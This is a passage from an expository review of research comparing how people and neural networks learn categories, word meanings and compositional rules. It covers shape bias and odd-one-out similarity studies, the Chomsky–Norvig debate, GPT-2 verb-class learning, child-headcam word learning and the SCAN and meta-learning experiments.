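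Lu and colleagues used a harder test, with pictures of scenes whose contents together form a large, simple shape. People see these shapes easily. The standard ResNet-50 identified 9% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs identified only 14%, despite its high shape bias, and internally it still grouped the pictures by scene. It had learned to ignore texture without learning to see a shape made out of other things. The network with the most infant-like training identified 36%, while GPT-4o identified 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%. Those last two models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

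### Choosing the odd one out

Recognising a cat by its shape only gets a learner to the category "cat". Researchers use the odd-one-out task to test whether a network also represents broader similarities, such as that cats are more like starfish than like cakes. A person or model sees three objects and picks the one that belongs least, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives examples. For a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. For a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they give more weight to features such as background colour.

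Psychologists measure how similar people find two objects by showing the pair with many different third objects and counting how often people group the pair together. The third object matters because similarity depends on context. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1977 to treating similarity as a fixed distance between two things, as *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts.

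A network that cannot answer questions can still take part. It turns each image into a long list of numbers, its representation of that image. The similarity of images i and j is the dot product of their lists,

s(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ,

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The pair with the highest similarity stays together, and the third image is the odd one out. To get a probability instead of a single choice, researchers use

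P(i and j stay together) = exp s(i, j) ÷ [exp s(i, j) + exp s(i, k) + exp s(j, k)].

If the similarity is 3 for the fox and the cat and 1 for each of the other pairs, the probability that the starfish is the odd one out is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 79%.

### Where classifiers failed, and how people's judgments changed them

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used this task to test networks at different levels of category. The researchers collected judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Some had three images from different categories, so people had to rely on broad similarities such as being alive. Others had three images from one category, and the rest had two from one category and one from another.

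The table shows how often each system agreed with the majority of people, in per cent. Guessing would give 33%. ViT-L is a large classifier trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP learned to match images with text. Where there are two figures, the second is the score after retraining.

| System | Three categories | One category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|
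| AlexNet | 38.4 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

ViT-L is far better than AlexNet at telling one category from another, but no better at judging broad similarities between categories, where it barely beats guessing. Increasing model size did not help either, as the small, medium and large versions of the same classifier scored 40.1%, 36.1% and 35.5% on triplets from three categories.

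The loss function helps to explain this, because it depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a lizard, giving probability to "leaf" raises the loss exactly as much as giving it to another reptile, so training does not directly push the network to place lizards closer to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one ImageNet classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background.

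Training networks on Ecoset, whose photographs were chosen to match human experience, did not solve the problem. Its categories follow the basic level, which Rosch found people use by default, but networks trained on it mostly agreed with people less often than networks trained on ImageNet did.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then used human judgments to reorganise the networks. They had millions of odd-one-out choices from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects, but too few images to retrain a large network without damaging its other abilities. They solved this problem in three steps.

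1. They took a large version of SigLIP, left its weights alone, and fitted a linear adjustment to its representations, x′ = Wx + b, so that the resulting similarities predicted people's choices. Agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, against an estimated ceiling of 67%.
2. They used this adjusted model as a teacher. It judged ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, each with two images from one broad cluster and one from another.
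3. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

For each triplet, the student's loss was

Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the three possible pairs. The second term penalises the student for moving its weights θ far from their original values θ₀, which helps to preserve what it already knew.

After retraining, every student agreed with the majority on the broad triplets more often than individual people agreed with one another. This doesn't mean the networks understood broad categories better than people, because the majority view averages out individual quirks and the students had trained to predict typical answers. The students' uncertainty also became more human. On the broad triplets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from between 0 and 0.2 to about 0.5.

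The retrained networks also did better on tasks that did not involve copying people's judgments. A simple classifier trained on the networks' representations, with one labelled image per category, became more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also rose when the classifier learned "dog" from some breeds and was tested on others. On natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Results on noisy or blurred pictures were more mixed, and SigLIP got slightly worse.

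The researchers' control experiments suggest that the human judgments explain only part of this improvement. With a teacher that had not been trained on the human choices, ViT-L's agreement on the broad triplets rose from 35.5% to 57.8%. About two-thirds of its improvement therefore came from copying a network that had been trained on images with text. DINOv2, which had started out much better, got worse with the same teacher, so it needed the human choices to improve.

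### Multimodal models without the retraining

Du, Fu and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to models that had not been retrained in this way (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names and descriptions of the THINGS objects, and showed photographs to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model. They collected answers to 4.7 million triplets from each model, or 0.44% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects.

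The researchers reversed the calculation used for image classifiers. They started with the choices and searched for a list of numbers for each object, so that the dot products between lists would predict the choices. No number could be negative, and most had to be close to zero. Under these constraints, each position in the list, or dimension, tends to have a meaning people can name. One dimension was high for animals, another for food, and others for vehicles or wooden objects.

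Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier researchers had derived from people's choices. Gemini had 42 dimensions that correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4, a fairly lenient standard, and ChatGPT had 31. The models' dimensions clearly captured broad categories. A simple procedure using only these dimensions assigned objects to the right one of 18 categories 83% of the time for ChatGPT and 78% for Gemini, compared with 87% for the dimensions from people.

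The models differed from people most in how they used appearance. People had dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model had dimensions specific to colours. In one case, people grouped objects by redness, while the language model grouped them by whether they were protective. The models also split some categories more finely than people did, for example separating livestock from wild animals.

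These results are closer to those of Muttenthaler and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again without the special retraining, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of the broad triplets, almost exactly as often as an individual person did. The networks that did worst had trained only on images and labels. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that representations from models trained only to predict text could predict people's judgments. Text often groups lizards with other animals, which ImageNet's labels never do.

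### Narrow training or hidden differences

The gap between networks and people may have come from narrow data and objectives, and the experiments support this well for the particular failures they tested. Researchers got networks to rely more on shape and less on texture by repainting the photographs or blurring them early in training, and moved them towards broad categories by adding text or human judgments. These methods all still adjust weights to reduce a loss, so the claim that statistical learning can find only surface regularities is wrong about object recognition. Sceptics were right, though, that more of the same training would not have been enough. ImageNet classifiers became larger and more accurate for a decade but learned almost nothing about which categories belong together.

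The other reading is that similar behaviour hides different representations. The ResNet-50 that preferred shapes but still grouped pictures by scene is an example. Du and colleagues report another possible case. Similarities calculated from the answers of Qwen2-VL, a small multimodal model, correlated with people's at 0.70. Similarities calculated from its internal image features correlated with people's at only 0.42, and with those from its own answers at 0.38. However, the researchers took those features from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part had used them, so the broad categories may arise later in the model.

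A model can also represent more than its answers show. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested how well vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, judge the slant of a textured surface. The models answered poorly, but the image-processing parts of four of them contained features that tracked the slant closely.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear adjustment to SigLIP's representations without changing its weights, its agreement with people on the broad triplets rose from 46.9% to 68.2%, nearly as high as after full retraining. The same adjustment raised ViT-L's agreement only from 35.5% to 41.8%. SigLIP had evidently learned the broad categories from images and text but gave them too little weight when comparing pictures, whereas ViT-L had mostly not learned them in a form that a linear adjustment could recover.

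## Learning word meanings: children and language models

Networks trained on both text and images learned broad categories that networks trained only on labels missed. Linguists have argued since the 1950s about how much of a language anyone could learn from statistics of this kind. In the best-known exchange, at an MIT symposium in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the growing use of probabilistic models that learn from enormous amounts of data.

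Chomsky answered that he saw some successes and a lot of failures, according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*. The successes he knew of combined statistics with facts about language. His example was how children find the words in continuous speech. In 1955 he had suggested that they could track how predictable each sound is from those before it, since the next sound should be easier to guess within a word than at its end. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead. It finds words much better if the learner also assumes that each word has one peak of stress.

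Chomsky said the other statistical work succeeded only at "approximating unanalyzed data". He argued that someone who filmed enough swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than a bee scientist, and someone who filmed the leaves outside Chomsky's office window could predict their movements better than a physicist, but neither would have explained anything. Physicists study balls on frictionless planes, which don't exist in nature, because they want to find principles, not make forecasts.

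In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig replied that accurate description and explanation develop together, and that a neat principle can be wrong. In a trillion words of English text, the spelling rule "I before E" gives the right order 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "species". Norvig conceded that a table of letter sequences would be more accurate than either rule but would give no concise insight into spelling.

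Norvig also argues that Chomsky's technical objections apply to only one kind of probabilistic model, the Markov chain, which predicts each word from a fixed number of previous words. If a sentence has more "evers" than that number, the model can't distinguish the grammatical "She never, ever, ever fiddles" from the ungrammatical "She never, ever, ever fiddle." Norvig accepts this, but other probabilistic models don't have the limitation. Chomsky also pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had encountered neither. Fernando Pereira found that a fairly simple statistical model trained on newspapers made the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, using only books published before 1955 to exclude Chomsky's own sentence, and found the grammatical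 version about 10,000 times more probable.

Norvig was right about what statistical models could learn, since language models now write grammatical English on any subject. Chomsky's complaint that such models don't explain language is harder to dismiss, because a network with billions of weights can predict text without anyone understanding how. But researchers can run experiments on a network, much as scientists do on bees, to find out what it learned and in what order.

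### Which a network learns first, the class or the word

Psychologists have two main accounts of how children learn grammar. On the abstraction-first account, children learn early that verbs fall into classes, then use those classes to learn individual verbs. This would explain mistakes such as "you can't happy me", in which a child extends a pattern to a word that doesn't allow it. On the exemplar-first account, children memorise particular phrases and generalise from them slowly. This would explain why young children often use a verb only in combinations they have heard.

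Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which account better describes GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, using 450 copies that other researchers had saved during its training. They compared 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell" and "grant", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "flee". Both kinds can come before "to the", but a person usually follows in one case and a place in the other. For each verb, the researchers collected sentences that broke off after "to the", recorded the probabilities the model gave to every possible next word, and averaged them. They then measured the difference between pairs of verbs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

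D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where P and Q are the two verbs' probabilities and M is their average. Suppose the only possible next words are "family" and "airport". If the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2 after "sell", and 0.2 and 0.8 after "walk", the divergence is about 0.28. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Early in training, every pair of verbs had a divergence near zero. Then verbs of giving began to differ from verbs of motion, about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ from one another. The classes were furthest apart around step 3,000, while individual verbs kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

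The study's title somewhat overstates this result. In a second pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", the class differences and the individual differences appeared at the same time. They also appeared together in tests of relative clauses and of which verbs need an object. The consistent finding is that GPT-2 never went through a period of learning verbs one by one.

The training text alone doesn't explain this. Jian and Manning built a comparison model that counts the words found near each verb. In that model, individual verbs became distinct first, and the classes emerged only after it had seen much more text. This is probably because a counting model keeps a separate tally for each verb, whereas a step of network training adjusts weights that all the verbs use. A sentence about selling can therefore change what the network predicts after "grant".

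The network's abstractions were also narrow. It learned relative clauses for verbs like "meet" by about step 950, but not for verbs like "give" until about step 1,900. Jian and Manning tested one small model on English verbs, so their results might not hold for larger models or other parts of grammar. Within those limits, the results are evidence against the idea that learning by prediction must begin with memorised phrases. A sceptic could object that a verb class is only a set of words with similar neighbours, which seems true, but linguists also identify word classes largely by where words can occur.

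### Using a category in context

Knowing that "airplane" is a noun is easier than knowing what follows from something being an airplane. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tests the second by separating three abilities. Memorising means completing "Airplanes are" with "fast". Generalising means doing the same for "Red airplanes are", since colour doesn't affect speed, but not for "Slow airplanes are". Adjusting to context means making "fast" more probable for airplanes with strong engines and less probable for airplanes with broken ones.

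Their measure compares the expected word with whatever word the model finds most probable:

score = log p("fast") − log p(most probable next word).

If "fast" has a probability of 0.05 and the leading word has 0.20, the score is ln 0.25, or about −1.39. If "fast" is the leading word, the score is 0. Mun and colleagues tested ten Pythia models and two Olmo 3 models, whose developers have published the training data, on 199 pairs of categories and features. They checked whether the scores were in a sensible order, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time.

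| Should score higher | Should score lower | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines | Airplanes | 82% in the smallest model, 50% in the largest |
| Airplanes | Red airplanes (small tolerance allowed) | 71% in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Red airplanes | Airplanes with broken engines | 45–58% |
| Airplanes with broken engines | Slow airplanes | 10–24% |

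Larger models retained the basic association better but adjusted it to context no better, or worse. The bottom row is the strangest result, because a model that had learned nothing about airplanes would have scored 50%. Perhaps the word "slow" makes "fast" more probable because the two often occur near each other. If so, this is the sort of surface regularity that sceptics describe.

The probability of the next word differs somewhat from a belief, since writers seldom say that airplanes with strong engines are fast. Mun and colleagues partly addressed this by letting the models write freely and having another model judge whether the text implied the feature. Those judgments correlated with the probability scores at 0.88. A bigger limitation is that they tested only base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, and the largest had 32 billion weights. GPT-4 did much better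 on the related question of wings and passengers, but it had also been trained further on answering questions.

The same researchers then trained a network of 68 million weights from scratch on simple children's stories, adding sentences about two invented categories, the poor "valins" and the fast "pezzdens". When the added sentences only repeated the fact, the network kept the association in irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but strengthened it in a favourable context only 3% of the time. When the sentences described contexts that mattered, these figures changed to 35% and 62% respectively. Sentences about exceptions nearly erased the association. A mixture of all the kinds worked best overall, but still got only 51% of comparisons right, against 41% to 49% for each kind alone.

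As when Geirhos and his colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs, the same network learned a different regularity from different data. But no mixture got the network to rank broken engines above "slow". When Mun and colleagues looked for the same effects in the real training data of Pythia and Olmo, the correlations were weak and mostly not statistically significant.

### Compression and typicality

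A category saves memory by leaving out detail, so a learner has to decide how much detail to keep. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how people and more than 40 language models make this trade-off. The human data came from experiments of the 1970s, including two by Rosch, in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, 34 in all. For the models, the researchers examined each model's internal representations of the words for these items.

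They first sorted these representations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the group with the nearest centre. The models' groups agreed moderately with human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, and Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, came close to modern models. So the boundaries between furniture, birds and fruit are evidently easy to recover from word co-occurrence, as Rosch's account of correlated features would suggest. In the one model they followed through training, most of this structure appeared in roughly the first fifth of the run.

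The researchers then gave each way of grouping N items a score, where lower is better:

score = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n] + average squared distance from each item to its group's centre.

Here n is the number of items in a group, and the part in brackets measures how much information the groups carry about which item is meant. Eight animals in a single group give 3 − 3 = 0 bits, but a trout and a robin are both far from the centre. Two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and the distances shrink. If every animal has its own group, the distances are zero but the groups carry the full 3 bits, so nothing has been compressed.

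Groups made from the models' representations always scored better than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the distances used in the score come from the models' representations, and k-means, which formed the groups, is designed to make those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse regardless of how people think. The score also correlated only weakly (−0.20) with results on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge.

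If a model represents birds as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT had the highest correlation among language models of its kind, at 0.38. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, language models do reproduce typicality judgments when researchers ask for them. These systems must therefore contain the information, even if the distance between two words is a poor way to find it.

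### What comes to mind for an abstract word

*The Grounding Gap*, in which 21 models connected abstract concepts with different properties than people did, shows the same contrast between asking directly and looking for a spontaneous effect. Grounding here means linking a word to experience, such as linking "art" to a colourful painting or a feeling of awe.

The researchers used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had listed the properties and situations that came to mind for abstract nouns. Each model gave four properties for each of 293 nouns, ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four types: things one senses or does, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. Each noun's profile was the share of answers in each type, such as half verbal associations and a quarter feelings. For each type, the researchers correlated the model's shares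 with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

The best model's score of 0.38 and the estimated ceiling of 0.97 for human agreement are averages of this kind. A second experiment, with 235 other abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for the ceiling. More capable models were not reliably closer to people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.26 each. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

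The models did far better when the researchers asked them to rate nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality. Larger models matched people's ratings more closely, and the best correlation was 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 nouns that both experiments used, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing properties.

So a low score on the listing task need not mean worse performance at anything else. The task has no right answers, and somebody who hears "justice" and thinks of courts and laws may understand it as well as somebody who thinks of anger at being cheated. The ceiling of 0.97 also applies to the averages of whole groups, and one person's four answers would match the group's profile much less closely. The way the models answer may come partly from training after the prediction stage, since the answers of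 models without that training were moderately closer to people's. The result does show that competent systems can have quite different associations from ours, which might matter when a task depends on guessing what another person will think of.

### How much language a child hears

None of these comparisons accounts for how much text the models needed. In the 1960s Chomsky objected that a child could not learn 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. Norvig replies that nobody thinks children learn parameters one at a time, and that adults do know billions of small facts about language, for example that people say "the big game" and not "the large game". This is a good answer about parameters, but it doesn't explain how a child learns from so few words.

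Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. The table assumes that this rate stays constant and leaves out reading. It converts tokens, the pieces of words that models work with, to words at the usual rough rate of three words per four tokens.

| Learner | Words |
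|---|---|
| Child by age 2 | 4–14 million |
| Child by age 10 | 20–70 million |
| BabyLM challenge | 10–100 million |
| OLMo-7B, the model Shani and colleagues followed through training | about 1.9 trillion |
| Olmo 3, one of the models in LECAT | about 4.5 trillion |

Olmo 3 therefore trained on about 64,000 to 225,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. The companies that make stronger models generally don't publish how much text they use, but the ratio for those models is probably at least as large.

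BabyLM is a competition to train language models on realistic amounts of text. Its limits are 10 million to 100 million words, according to *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026). A child would take between one and a half and five years to hear the smaller amount and between 14 and 50 years to hear the larger, so the upper limit is more than a baby would hear. Vong and Lake cite several studies in which networks learned some grammar and word meanings from data on this scale, or even from recordings of one child. The 8.5 million words of parents' speech that McCoy and Griffiths used fall just below BabyLM's range.

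### Learning words through one child's camera

Vong and colleagues came closest to giving a network a child's experience. Their data came from a head-mounted camera that one child wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video they used contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances (about 225,000 words). The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and between 0.8% and 2.2% of the words he would have heard.

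They trained one network to turn a video frame into a list of numbers, and another to do the same for an utterance. The two lists should match when the frame and the utterance occurred together. For a frame v and a batch of utterances u, the probability of the correct pairing is

p(correct utterance) = exp(v · u₁ / τ) ÷ Σ exp(v · uⱼ / τ),

where u₁ is the utterance that went with the frame, the sum runs over the whole batch, and τ sets how sharply the network must choose. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, as in an ordinary classifier, plus a matching term for choosing the frame that goes with an utterance. Nobody told the network that "ball" names an object, or which part of the picture to attend to.

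The researchers gave the network a test that resembled those used with infants. It received a word and four pictures and had to choose the matching picture, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some pictures were frames from the child's videos, covering 22 words. Others were photographs of single objects on a white background, covering 64 words.

| System | Frames from the child's videos (%) | Objects on white (%) |
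|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the child's recordings | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same, with an untrained image network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The shuffled version did no better than guessing, so the network had learned from what the child was seeing when somebody spoke. On frames like those in the training videos, the network came close to CLIP, which had trained on far more data. But CLIP scored only 66.7%, which suggests that part of this test is ambiguous. Some pictures show both a floor and a toy, for instance.

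The photographs on white backgrounds are the better test of abstraction, and the network scored above 50% with them on only 16 of the 64 words. Preissler and Carey found that toddlers of about the same age can apply a new word from a line drawing to the real object. Limited training data may partly explain the network's low scores, since "ball" appeared 481 times but "kayak" and "pizza" only three times each.

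One of the network's errors shows what learning from co-occurrence can miss. Adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network connected "hand" with sand. A child could avoid this by noticing where the speaker was looking, or by assuming that sand already had a name. However, the network learned without instruction that "stairs" covers two different-looking things, a wooden staircase indoors and a blue one outside. Older psychological theories needed a special mechanism to explain this kind of learning.

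The network also had several advantages over a child. It read transcripts with the word boundaries marked, so it avoided the problem Chomsky used as his example in 2011. It went through the same recordings many times. The child had also done part of its work by choosing where to point the camera. But the network saw only still frames, which makes verbs hard to learn, and it couldn't touch anything or ask questions.

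Vong and Lake have since repeated the experiment with over 500 hours of video from three children, using software to transcribe the speech. They trained a separate network on each child's recordings, and the best scores on a new test of 41 words were 51%, 49% and 43%. The original result was therefore not unique to one child. The parents of the child whose network scored lowest often talked about things that were not in view.

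More data helped only a little. For the first child, roughly 3.5 times as much data raised the score on the original test from 57% to 63%. A more sophisticated language network made no consistent difference. On white backgrounds, the best networks still scored only about 37%, 30% and 28%. Vong and Lake suggest that the extra videos showed more of the same rooms and toys, which would mean the training data lacked variety as much as quantity.

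### Does the difference in data matter?

Lake told Scientific American that today's models can generalise from less input than they get. The camera experiments support this for common nouns in familiar rooms, but they leave most of a two-year-old's abilities unexplained. Defenders of statistical learning have several replies to the wider comparison between children and language models.

Evolution has shaped a newborn's brain over a very long time, so a fair comparison with language models would count that as training too. Norvig agrees with Chomsky that people have some inborn ability to learn language, but thinks nobody knows whether it is specific to language or part of a more general ability. Vong and colleagues say their results show that a learner can begin learning word meanings without strong inborn biases, but don't rule out that children have them.

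The reply seems right but incomplete, because whatever evolution supplies must be compact. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs with four possible letters each, so it can carry at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format. People also cannot have inherited the concept of a kayak or a pizza. Evolution must have provided something more like a good way of learning, which a sceptic can say current methods lack. McCoy and Griffiths's experiment is some evidence that training can supply it, though they took the bias from a model that people had designed.

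Others reply that counting words understates what a child receives, because children also see, touch and move things, and hear tone of voice. Recording all the child's waking hours over those 19 months, at the same rate as the recordings Vong and colleagues used, would have produced about 68 million frames. CLIP's 400 million images are only about six times as many, though most of the child's frames would have been nearly identical to the one before.

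Children also choose what they look at. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) reports an eye-tracking study in which infants who heard an object's name settled on one object rather than looking around at many. This makes each word they hear more useful than the same word paired with a random video frame. Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven natural examples to their network, which roughly indicates how much data good selection could save. But richer input can't fully explain children's advantage, because children born blind also learn to talk, and networks given a sample of a child's sights and words together did not come close to a child's ability.

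The most practical reply is that efficiency hardly matters when text and computing power are plentiful. A company has to train a model only once and can then copy it as often as it likes. If the aim is a machine that can do what people do, it doesn't have to learn from as little language as a child does. This reply is strong for ordinary words, because people have written an enormous amount about things like airplanes and spoons.

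It is weaker where examples are scarce and hard to produce, as with a rare disease or a customer's unusual way of doing business. The grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus directly test learning from few examples, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regards models' poorer generalisation as a basic remaining problem. More text also doesn't guarantee more flexible knowledge. In LECAT, larger models were better at remembering that airplanes are fast, but no better at working out what a broken engine would change.

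## Using a new word in familiar patterns: tests of combination

A child who has just learned the word "skip" can usually understand "skip backwards" or "skip around a cone twice" without having heard either phrase. This is an example of compositionality, the ability to build and understand new combinations from known parts and rules.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used this ability to argue that the mind is not a neural network. They pointed out that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". A tourist who memorises separate phrases from a phrase book, by contrast, might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the connection between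 such abilities systematicity.

They explain it by saying that thoughts have parts. If a mind represents the first sentence by filling the two places in loves(x, y) with John and the girl, it has everything it needs to represent the second. A neural network could have one pattern of activity for the first sentence and an unrelated pattern for the second, and being a network doesn't guarantee that it will have both.

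A rule such as "x twice means x x" is abstract because it leaves out everything about x. Averaging over examples may miss such a rule. Suppose a learner has stored "walk twice" with the actions WALK WALK and "run twice" with RUN RUN. It can average these examples or find the one closest to "jump twice", but neither method will produce JUMP JUMP. The learner needs a pattern with a slot that any verb can fill.

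### Learning to jump twice

Brenden Lake, who had helped to design Bayesian program learning, and the linguist Marco Baroni turned this argument into an experiment. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK,

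because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. They trained 180 versions of the recurrent network, a design that reads a command one word at a time and was then the leading method in machine translation. The table shows the best score on each test, averaged over five training runs.

| Commands in the test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8 |
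| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3 |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2 |

The random test was easy because the parts of each test command had appeared in many training commands. "Turn left" was easy for a similar reason: its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands like "walk left", so it had appeared in long sequences during training, whereas JUMP had appeared only alone. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set, the score on other combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network could learn to combine the new verb, but it needed separate training examples to do so, even though it already used "twice" correctly with every other verb.

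*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. The "jump" test was also somewhat unfair, as Lake and Baroni partly acknowledged, because nothing in the training data showed that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, which people know from English.

### An invented language of coloured circles

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, avoided this problem by testing people and machines on a language that none of them knew. It has seven made-up words, and the meaning of an instruction is a row of coloured circles. The participants saw 14 examples and then had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions. The words and colours varied from person to person. Here are eight of the examples under one assignment:

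| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| fep | red |
| dax | yellow |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red |

One of the new instructions is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer" appears only by itself in the examples, as "jump" does in SCAN. The solution takes three steps.

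1. "Zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "gazzer zup fep" is green red green.
2. "Wif" repeats a colour three times, so "dax wif" is yellow yellow yellow.
3. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, and the last example shows that it applies after the other rules. The answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 gave exactly the right circles 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples, as it is here. In 24.4% of their errors, they gave one circle for each word, as if "wif" and "kiki" were colours too. In 23.3% of their errors on instructions with the swapping word, they left the colours in the order of the words, which here would be green red green yellow yellow yellow. A second group, who had to guess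 the meaning of such instructions without any examples, mostly followed the same two patterns, so people seem to have these expectations before they see any examples.

### Training on a hundred thousand small languages

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but a very small one with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning on 100,000 invented languages, each with four colour words and three rule words whose meanings were chosen at random. For each language, the network received 14 examples and had to respond to new instructions. The researchers kept the language that people had learned out of the training set and did not change the weights during the test, so the network had to infer the words' meanings from the examples alone.

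| Learner | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7 |
| Meta-trained network, best run, most probable answer | 100 |
| Meta-trained network, average run, most probable answer | 92.9 |
| Meta-trained network, best run, answers sampled by probability | 82.4 |
| Same design, trained only on the 14 examples | 0 |
| GPT-4, examples and questions in order of length | 58 |
| GPT-4, examples and questions in random order | 14 |

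When Lake and Baroni sampled the network's answers, it also made both common human errors. Answering with one circle per word accounted for 56.3% of its errors, and keeping the original order accounted for 13.8% of its errors involving the swapping word. This is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately replaced the correct answers to a fifth of the training questions with answers from a procedure that imitated these errors. The network did not need to train on the errors to be accurate, though, since a version trained only on correct answers averaged 93.6%.

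Meta-learning also solved the "jump" test. The researchers shuffled the meanings of SCAN's verbs and directions from one training task to the next, so the network had to infer them from examples. Its error rate on new combinations with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same design with ordinary training. But it got all of the longer commands wrong.

### Did the network learn the rules?

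Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, because an ordinary network with no built-in machinery for handling symbols had become systematic through practice. They suggested that children might also get better at combining words by practising, though not by studying thousands of invented languages.

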